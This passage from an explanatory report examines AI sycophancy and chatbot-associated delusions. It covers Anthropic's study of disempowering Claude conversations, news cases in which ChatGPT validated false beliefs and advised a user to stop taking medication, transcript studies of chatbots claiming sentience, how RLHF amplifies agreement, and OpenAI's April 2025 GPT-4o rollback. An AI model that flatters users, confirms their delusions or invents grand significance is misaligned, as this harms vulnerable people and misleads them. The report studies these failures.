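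Suppose the woman with doubts about the flu shot says that the nurse at her clinic seemed evasive about side effects. The chatbot tells her this was a sharp observation and adds, truthfully, that some clinics receive payments for meeting vaccination targets. In her next message, she assumes the nurse was hiding something and asks how money leads clinics to hide side effects. The conversation now contains both her suspicion and the chatbot's agreement, and the chatbot explains how financial incentives can distort medical advice. When her brother sends her a large safety study, she asks the chatbot about it, and the chatbot mentions that the manufacturer paid for the study.

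The study should have made her less worried, but she now sees it as further evidence of the influence of money. By BonJour's criteria, her beliefs have become more coherent, because they are more connected and contain one fewer anomaly. They have also become harder to correct. If she expects the industry to produce reassuring studies whether or not the shot is safe, such studies have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for her and barely affect her beliefs. Funding can bias research, which is a reason to give the study less weight, but she gives it none.

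To test the idea of a loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played a chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The researchers gave the users different levels of paranoia and the chatbot one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (coefficient 0.45), and paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (0.37).

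This is evidence that the model adapts to paranoid text, but not that people do, because the experiment had no human participants. The researchers also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They chose these personas to imitate what a chatbot might become after a long conversation, but whether chatbots do change this way is part of what needs to be proved.

The user may experience what the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues call "epistemic drift", a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures" (quoted in Nielsen and Osler, *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, 2026). She may trust the chatbot over other sources, consider the theory she built with it more reliable than the consensus, or stop finding mainstream knowledge relevant. Any of these would cut her off from independent sources that could have corrected her.

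Nielsen and Osler think chatbots can also change something deeper than a person's beliefs, her sense of what is real. Other people help her tell what is real from what only seems real to her, because they have their own views of the world and resist hers. A chatbot feels like another person but mostly repeats her own view back to her. She may therefore feel that she shares a world with someone while hers becomes more private. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift". The idea describes a change that a list of false beliefs would miss, but they don't say how to measure it, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary loneliness or a new religious conviction.

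### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Simulations can't show how often this happens. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain of Anthropic and their colleagues looked for it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Clio, a tool in which AI models read and summarize conversations so that researchers can study patterns without reading users' messages.

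A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, to replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, and to lead her to act against her own values. The ratings for reality distortion had four levels.

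| Rating | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information |

Opus rated 0.076% of the conversations as severe, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones.

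These ratings describe only what the chatbot did. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus also looked for signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying that the puzzle pieces fit together or acting on a false belief. It found such "actualized" reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (95% confidence interval: 0.045% to 0.052%). This figure includes moderate cases, so dividing it by the 0.076% rated severe does not give the share of severe cases in which the user adopted the belief. Some users had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

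Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion into 132 clusters to see how the distortion arose. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, followed by false precision, in which the chatbot gives exact answers to questions nobody could answer exactly. Outright fabrication was rare. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling.

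In one cluster, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, the chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using phrases such as "smoking gun". Users took each confirmation as new evidence and built theories that nothing could refute. In another cluster, people who believed they had a cosmic mission cited agreement from other companies' chatbots as further support, as if those chatbots were independent witnesses.

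In most of the reality-distortion clusters, the distortion grew over time, and users rarely tested their beliefs against anything outside the conversation. This fits the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. When users wanted moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was toxic, the pattern mostly stayed stable. One possible reason is that users can keep fitting new events into a factual theory, while a verdict on a partner only needs repeating.

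The overall rates are low partly because many people use Claude for programming. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of these had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Disempowerment was more common when users were more vulnerable.

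Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating that close could still call a moderate case severe. Opus also couldn't tell from a transcript whether a partner was lying or a neighbour was stalking the user, so some of the beliefs that Claude validated may have been true. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so the actualized figure would not include someone who acted on a false belief a week later. They consider that figure a likely lower bound, and they expect rates to differ for other companies' chatbots.

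### The trend, user approval and the preference-model test

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Actualized cases also rose that summer but fell towards the end of the period.

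The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, which suggests the new models aren't the whole explanation. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, since the rate also rose within those topics. The people giving ratings may have changed. If a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will use the thumbs-down button to report them, and emotional conversations will make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common overall.

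Conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Conversations in which users had actually adopted a false belief also scored above average, but those in which users had acted against their own values scored well below average, often because the users regretted a message that Claude had drafted. People can notice that a message didn't sound like them, but someone who has adopted a false belief thinks she has learned something. We don't know how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer.

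Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict people's ratings. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 3,600 test conversations with Claude's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 answers to each. Best-of-*N* sampling selects the answer that the preference model scores highest out of *N* of these. If the model favoured disempowering answers, they would be selected more often as *N* grew.

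The share of disempowering answers stayed about the same when the preference model did the selecting, although a selector that always avoided such answers could have reduced it. The preference model therefore favored these answers less than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did not reliably protect against them. The test used artificial prompts, and the Claude model that classified the answers sometimes judged the same advice differently because one version added "but you know best". For that reason, Sharma and colleagues think the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

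### Reported cases

Individual stories brought these spirals to public attention. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. ChatGPT told him he was one of a few souls placed in a false world to wake it from within. It also advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine.

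Two months later, Hill and Dylan Freedman reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto. He began with a question about pi, and over three weeks he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether this was real, and it assured him that it was. He stopped believing it when he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Gemini had not been part of the earlier conversation, so its answer was more independent evidence than another reassurance from ChatGPT would have been.

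ChatGPT told both men things that were false, so neither is a pure case of non-deceptive influence. Jaswant Singh Chail's case is a little closer. Nielsen and Osler recount that Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, after a Replika chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend called his plan "very wise". That is praise rather than a factual claim, but the chatbot also said it was impressed, which implies a feeling.

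Chandra and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. They also reported that people had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. These figures don't show how common such cases are, because they depend on who comes forward, and a reported link doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death.

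Psychiatric records depend less on publicity. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark searched the notes of thousands of patients for signs of harm from chatbots. They found cases of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging self-harm or worsening eating disorders, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They identified 38 patients, not all of them with delusions. The search could find only what clinicians had asked about and written down, so it probably missed some cases. A note can also record only a clinician's suspicion that a chatbot made the patient worse.

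### Transcripts of spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features a message might have and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to identify them. In a sample of 560 judgements, Gemini's matched the human majority's 77.9% of the time.

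About half the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that the AI was sentient. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' definition. In 37.5%, the chatbot gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance, for example by telling one person that an insight was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions. The chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against the user's theory, as in the flu-shot example.

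The 70% figure is hard to interpret without logs from people who came to no harm. The researchers' definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots also do when helping with routine tasks such as tax returns. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the features they studied also occur in ordinary conversations and shouldn't be used to diagnose delusional ones.

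They also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, they went on at least 50% longer. Such messages may have drawn people in, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted them. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same within its next three messages.

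In all but one log, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and many of the chatbots claimed abilities they didn't have. So these logs don't show a delusional spiral built entirely from selected truths either. Nor do the severe conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study, even where Claude fabricated nothing, because "this is stalking" is a false statement if nobody is stalking the user. Spirals built only from truths have so far appeared only in simulations. Real transcripts are better evidence that agreement and repetition can accompany a spiral than that true statements alone can cause one.

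Most of the logs come from older models, and newer ones might behave better. To test this, *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots 677 excerpts, totalling 12,591 turns, from the histories of 18 users who had reported spirals, and checked how the chatbots continued. They still showed the behaviours associated with spirals. Since the histories were fixed, the test can't show whether a newer chatbot would have let the conversation reach that point.

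A long conversation history affects models differently. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that some models adopted the delusional view from the earlier conversation, while others treated that conversation as evidence to evaluate and became safer. Testing only short conversations can therefore make a dangerous model look safe and miss the strengths of a better one.

### Is "AI psychosis" a distinct condition?

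Newspapers often call these cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a serious disturbance in a person's grasp of reality. It can include hallucinations, disorganised thinking and delusions, which are beliefs that don't change in response to evidence. The reported cases mostly involve only delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compared the cases with standard diagnostic criteria and found that hallucinations were rare and disordered speech was not prominent. Some chatbot users willingly hand over decisions to the chatbot, whereas patients with classic psychosis may feel that an outside force controls their thoughts.

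Au Yeung and colleagues see practical reasons for recognising a distinct condition. Doctors would be more likely to ask about chatbots, researchers could count cases by the same criteria, and companies would face pressure to act. They also think it may be new for a machine to help people work out the details of their delusions, although people have long had delusions about machines.

Nielsen and Osler suspect that chatbots have only given an old kind of delusion a new subject. A record from 1810 describes a similar case, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. A belief that one's neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatments. Grouping patients by chatbot involvement could hide such differences. Some of these patients may have acute and transient psychotic disorder,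 an existing diagnosis for delusions that begin suddenly and often clear up within weeks.

The label can also be too broad. Public discussion often includes the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, though a person can be suicidal without being psychotic. Falling in love with a chatbot is not a delusion in itself, and people who have done so may be less willing to talk about it if they fear being called psychotic. For now, "AI-associated delusions" seems the better term, because it names the main symptom without implying a cause.

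The dispute over causes is harder to settle. Morrin's review of press reports found that chatbots may validate or amplify delusions, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis, according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and that people with mental illness are more often isolated, so they have fewer people to check a belief against. Drugs can also be involved, as with a patient described in Caldwell and Ho's *Machine madness* (2025), whose AI-related psychosis occurred alongside substance-induced psychosis.

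In another published case, a woman's delusions cleared up with treatment but returned three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and kept using chatbots intensively, so it is unclear which of these contributed most to the relapse. In a 2026 case, a man in his twenties developed delusions after using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. His delusions are harder to attribute to earlier illness because he had no personal or family history of mental illness, but psychosis often first appears at about that age, regardless of chatbot use.

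Mental illness may also cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. A person entering a manic episode sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot instead. In both cases, heavy use would be an early symptom, but a family looking back would see that it came before the breakdown.

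Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, clinics would probably be seeing many more cases. The lack of such a rise would be evidence against a large effect but not a small one. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year without any effect from chatbots, then a billion chatbot users would include 250,000 new cases a year. Some of those people will have used a chatbot heavily just before they fell ill, so coincidence alone could produce hundreds of striking stories. But if chatbots raised the number of cases by just 1%, there would be 2,500 more a year. That is many times the number anyone has documented, and national statistics might not show the increase.

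In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is close to Sharma and colleagues' 0.076%, but OpenAI counted people in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. OpenAI's estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributes to these symptoms, because it includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, and there is no matching figure for similar people who don't use it.

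A chatbot that did not start a patient's delusion could still delay her recovery by confirming her suspicions every night, or persuade her to stop her medication. Au Yeung and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. Such studies could show whether heavy use usually begins before the first symptoms, and whether people who stop using chatbots recover sooner.

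## Why user approval and revenue favour agreement over accuracy

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. This was apparently unintended, as OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy. Incentives can make a chatbot too agreeable at three stages. Training rewards answers that people rate highly, product teams favour versions that bring users back, and the company earns money from people who keep using or paying for the product. There is fairly strong evidence that ratings can favour agreement, and return visits helped at least one flattering version reach the public. The effect of revenue is mostly inferred.

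### What raters reward

The finding that ratings favour agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which analysed people's choices between pairs of answers in Anthropic's training data. The researchers described each pair by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others were equal. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which one people chose. But people also favoured truthful answers, so agreement and accuracy conflict only when the user is wrong.

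Later work suggests that the preference is small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined Anthropic's data and two other datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If a user correctly says that the flu shot can't give her flu, raters who prefer the answer that agrees with her are rewarding accuracy. The paper also cites Cheng and others, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

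Small margins can still matter, because training enlarges them.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

Suppose a user is mistaken about something, and raters prefer the answer that agrees with her to the one that corrects her 55% of the time. A reward model, another name for a preference model, turns such comparisons into a score for each answer. In the usual method, called the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other:

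reward gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

Developers then adjust the chatbot to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result about where this process ends if it works perfectly. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / *T*)

where a smaller *T* means a weaker penalty, so the chatbot moves further in pursuit of reward. If *T* is 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4. A chatbot that agreed with this user half the time before training will agree 88% of the time afterwards.

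The raters still prefer agreement only 55% of the time. The increase happens because training pushes the model to give the better-liked answer as often as possible, even when only a narrow majority prefers it. Similarly, a canteen that can cook only one dish would serve everyone chips if 55% of diners preferred them to salad.

The result depends on how often the chatbot initially agreed and how strongly developers optimise it for raters' approval. In this table, the raters' preference is fixed at 55%, and the values of *T* are only illustrative.

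| Agreement before training | After, *T* = 1 | After, *T* = 0.1 | After, *T* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the original model is confident of its answer whatever the user thinks. This may be one reason why chatbots seldom agree that a square has five sides but often take a user's side in a quarrel.

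Researchers tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest.

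The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling to pick the highest-scoring answers. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens a bias towards agreement that the reward model already has, rather than creating one. These were mostly trivia questions, and the leading companies use private reward models that may behave differently. The Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not change the share of disempowering answers.

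A reward model can favour correction on average even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose that in nine pairs of answers out of ten, raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55% to 45%. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is dangerous, and 99% prefer the correction. The average gap in log-odds is (9 × 0.20 − 4.60) / 10, or −0.28, which favours correction.

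Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings produces more sycophancy when the raters wrote the questions themselves, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They did not test this. If they are right, the thumbs-up button in a chatbot is a particularly risky source of training data, since the person pressing it is nearly always the one who asked.

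### Prendergast's yes-men

Economists have studied a similar problem among employees. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast showed how subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best price for a product. A worker can research it, and the harder he works, the better his estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody ever learns the true number, she can judge his work only by how close his estimate is to hers.

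It is reasonable to pay a worker according to how closely his estimate matches his boss's. Both are estimating the same number, so a worker who has done careful research will usually come closer to her figure than one who guessed. The problem arises when he has some idea of what she thinks, because he can then adjust his answer to match hers.

Suppose an employee's research points to $100, but he has heard that his manager favours $60. He gives the rumour a 50% chance of being right and otherwise expects her estimate to be $100 on average. If his bonus falls with the square of the gap between their figures, his best report is $80. If he knows she favours $60, he will report $60. She then learns nothing from the research, pays him in full and may take his report as confirmation of her own estimate.

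Prendergast concludes that firms may do better without this kind of incentive pay. Workers would stay honest but have less reason to make an effort.

A person who rates a chatbot's answers is in much the same position as a boss whose employees tell her what she wants to hear. Employees may have to rely on rumours to learn the boss's opinion, but users often state theirs in the question, which makes them easier to flatter. Training on the ratings adjusts the chatbot towards answers that people rate highly, much as an employee who wants a bonus learns to please the boss. Developers can't simply drop ratings, because they use them to make answers clear and useful.

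Developers can avoid rewarding agreement over accuracy when they can check a model's answers. They can run tests on code and use a program to verify a mathematical proof, so the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion. They have no such test for questions such as whether a user was rude to her sister.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company explained what went wrong in two posts. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds accounts from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

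According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early view was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

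Such a change can reverse which response the reward favours, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal favours correction by 0.10 and users' ratings favour agreement by 0.20. If the ratings get a fifth of the total weight, the combined reward favours correction by 0.04. If they get half, it favours agreement by 0.05. With *T* at 0.1, a chatbot that started at even odds would agree 40% of the time under the first weighting and 62% under the second.

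Engineers made many versions of the update, shortlisted a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small share of users. The winner was a version employees called HH.

| Check before release | Result for HH |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | They preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
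| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team that handled ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that this team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team's discussion was outside the formal tests, but the employees' account makes the release look less like an oversight. OpenAI does say that it weighed the experts' doubts against the good results, launched because users had responded well, and was wrong to do so.

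A company that picks the version with the highest return rate optimises for whatever brings people back, even if it never trains a model on return visits. Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and HH scored well on them. Both facts are well documented, but it is less clear that flattery was the reason for HH's score, since HH differed from the other versions in several ways.

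Other evidence fits that explanation without proving it. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people enjoyed talking to the sycophantic chatbots more, but people who enjoy a conversation may not return for another. In the logs of delusional spirals, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to go on longer after the chatbot said that users or their ideas had grand significance, but users who were already absorbed may have prompted those remarks.

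An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often do return because it is useful, but they may also return because they have become dependent. OpenAI and researchers at MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and on average the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely or troubled people use it more. Either way, a return visit doesn't show that the previous conversation helped.

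### The rollback

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was flattering too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and this was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. The wish to preserve those gains helped keep an overly agreeable model as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

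In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This should help if people tire of flattery or come to regret the advice. It would help less with someone who acquires a false belief and stays pleased with it, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave such conversations above-average ratings. Rewarding satisfaction over months also brings back the problem with recommender systems, because a company can earn the reward by changing what users want.

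### Users who wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many subscribers complained that they had lost an enthusiastic companion. Eisikovits and Turner describe in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* how Altman had to acknowledge that the company had botched the change, and how it restored subscribers' access to GPT-4o.

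In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In the same month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could now choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

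Users protested again when OpenAI finally set 13 February 2026 as GPT-4o's retirement date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day by then. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had in late 2025. The figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, since GPT-5 had replaced it as the default.

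These protests show that many people valued warmth, but not that they wanted false agreement. Commercial chatbots tend to combine warmth with agreement, so a user who misses the warmth can seem to be asking for the agreement. A company that looks only at usage figures can't tell which of the two users miss.

### Subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI earns money from subscribers, business customers, developers who pay by use, and advertisers, and these sources of revenue don't all reward the same behaviour. A subscriber pays the same fee however long she talks, and every answer uses computing power that the company pays for, so it gains from her renewing rather than from each extra hour. The person who pays for a business licence may never use the chatbot. Developers pay OpenAI more when their customers talk for longer.

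ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By 31 August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes the expansion as a way to help cover the cost of AI.

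ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annualized rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That rate was measured at a seasonal peak and may not last. Even $3 billion a year is only about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so this income depends on a great many conversations.

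One worry is that advertisers could pay for favourable answers. OpenAI uses separate systems to select advertisements and write ChatGPT's replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The advertising system finds possible advertisements by turning the conversation into search queries and by using a language model to interpret the chat and suggest others. It also runs auctions, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Because the systems are separate, a slow advertising service doesn't delay the reply.

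This separation should make it harder for advertisers to buy a sentence in an answer. But the company still has an interest in keeping people talking, since each conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. An honest answer can also affect the value of the ad space beside it. If a chatbot persuades a user that she can't afford a new kitchen, kitchen companies have less reason to bid to show her ads. These are reasons to watch for an effect, but they don't show that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers.

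Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* goes further, calling the reinforcement of users' beliefs a retention strategy in most commercial chatbots. It cites a catalogue of 37 manipulative design patterns that apply to chatbots, including presenting information selectively to reinforce beliefs. A catalogue can show that a design is possible or common, but not why a company adopted it. The record on GPT-4o supports a weaker charge, that OpenAI chose a version users liked despite its own experts' doubts and had no test that would have shown why users liked it.

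### Pressures in the other direction

Companies also have reasons to want less sycophancy. A firm that uses a chatbot to review contracts loses money if the chatbot approves a bad clause, so the firm should be willing to pay for a model that objects. This argument is sensible, but it rests on what professional customers need rather than on evidence of what they buy. It is strongest where mistakes soon become obvious, as in programming. A manager who asks whether her strategy is sound may not find out for years. If she also chooses which chatbot the firm uses, she has to judge its advice against her own opinion, like the boss in Prendergast's model.

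Reputation had a clear effect in April 2025. Individual users had liked HH in the trial before the release. Once everyone had it, people could compare its replies and mock them, and OpenAI began to reverse course two days after completing the release. Ridicule works best against flattery that looks absurd to outsiders. It is unlikely to correct a chatbot that tells a user only about allergic reactions to the flu shot, because that answer doesn't look absurd.

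Legal costs are growing too. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT about it, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven other parties sued in November, with claims including wrongful death and negligence, according to PolitiFact. OpenAI has since added safeguards such as alerts to parents, but it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, because its safety team was already working on protections for vulnerable users in June. The lawsuits concern deaths and mental health emergencies, and someone who has merely become too sure that she was right about her sister is unlikely to sue.

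There is some evidence of improvement. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The MIT researchers also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

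These tests cover the kind of failure that leads to news stories and lawsuits. Ye and colleagues noted that GPT-5 still scored badly on the ELEPHANT benchmark, which tests everyday sycophancy. Other scores are hard to use as a measure of progress. SycEval, for instance, found sycophancy in 58% of the exchanges it tested, but Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that it also counts agreement with users who are right. A model could therefore lower its score by refusing to admit its mistakes.

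### Whether the market corrects it

Cheng and colleagues wrote that, because users prefer sycophantic chatbots, there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust*, 2026). *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001) argues, by contrast, that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the market automatically corrects the problem, which persists mainly in government.

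That reply is reasonable for the firm in Prendergast's model. If the boss sets a bad price because her staff agreed with her, the firm loses sales. But a chatbot company is in the position of the yes-man. Bad advice harms the user, and the company keeps her money unless she discovers the mistake and blames the chatbot. A programmer may discover a mistake the same afternoon. A woman who skips her flu shot on a chatbot's advice may well avoid flu that winter, and then she has no reason to think the advice was bad.

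The market will therefore probably correct mistakes that customers notice, but it may make the others harder to notice. Sun and Wang found that people could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please them, according to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*. But participants trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them without flattering them. A company that wanted to be trusted would therefore remove the compliments and keep the agreement. Its chatbot could then be less irritating but just as misleading, since Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts did more than validation to make political views extreme.

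A rival could try to attract customers with a franker chatbot. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77% wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrective information, Tech and Social Cohesion reports. But people answering a survey are thinking about AI in general, while a user rating a reply is thinking about her own opinion, and the users who tried HH preferred it. It is also unclear how much frankness people would choose if they could compare several levels. A group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete, is testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy.

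The market also sometimes corrects sycophancy. User complaints led OpenAI to withdraw HH, but six months later competition was pushing the company back towards a chatbot that more people would want to return to.

These pressures do not fully determine what a company does. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI competed with Anthropic for many of the same customers, but still had no such test in its release process three years later.

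## What reduces these effects

The easiest way to make a chatbot less sycophantic is to add a sentence to the instructions it receives with every conversation. Developers can also retrain the model, users can change how they ask, and a few laws apply. Most of these remedies make a chatbot agree less, but few address which facts it includes.

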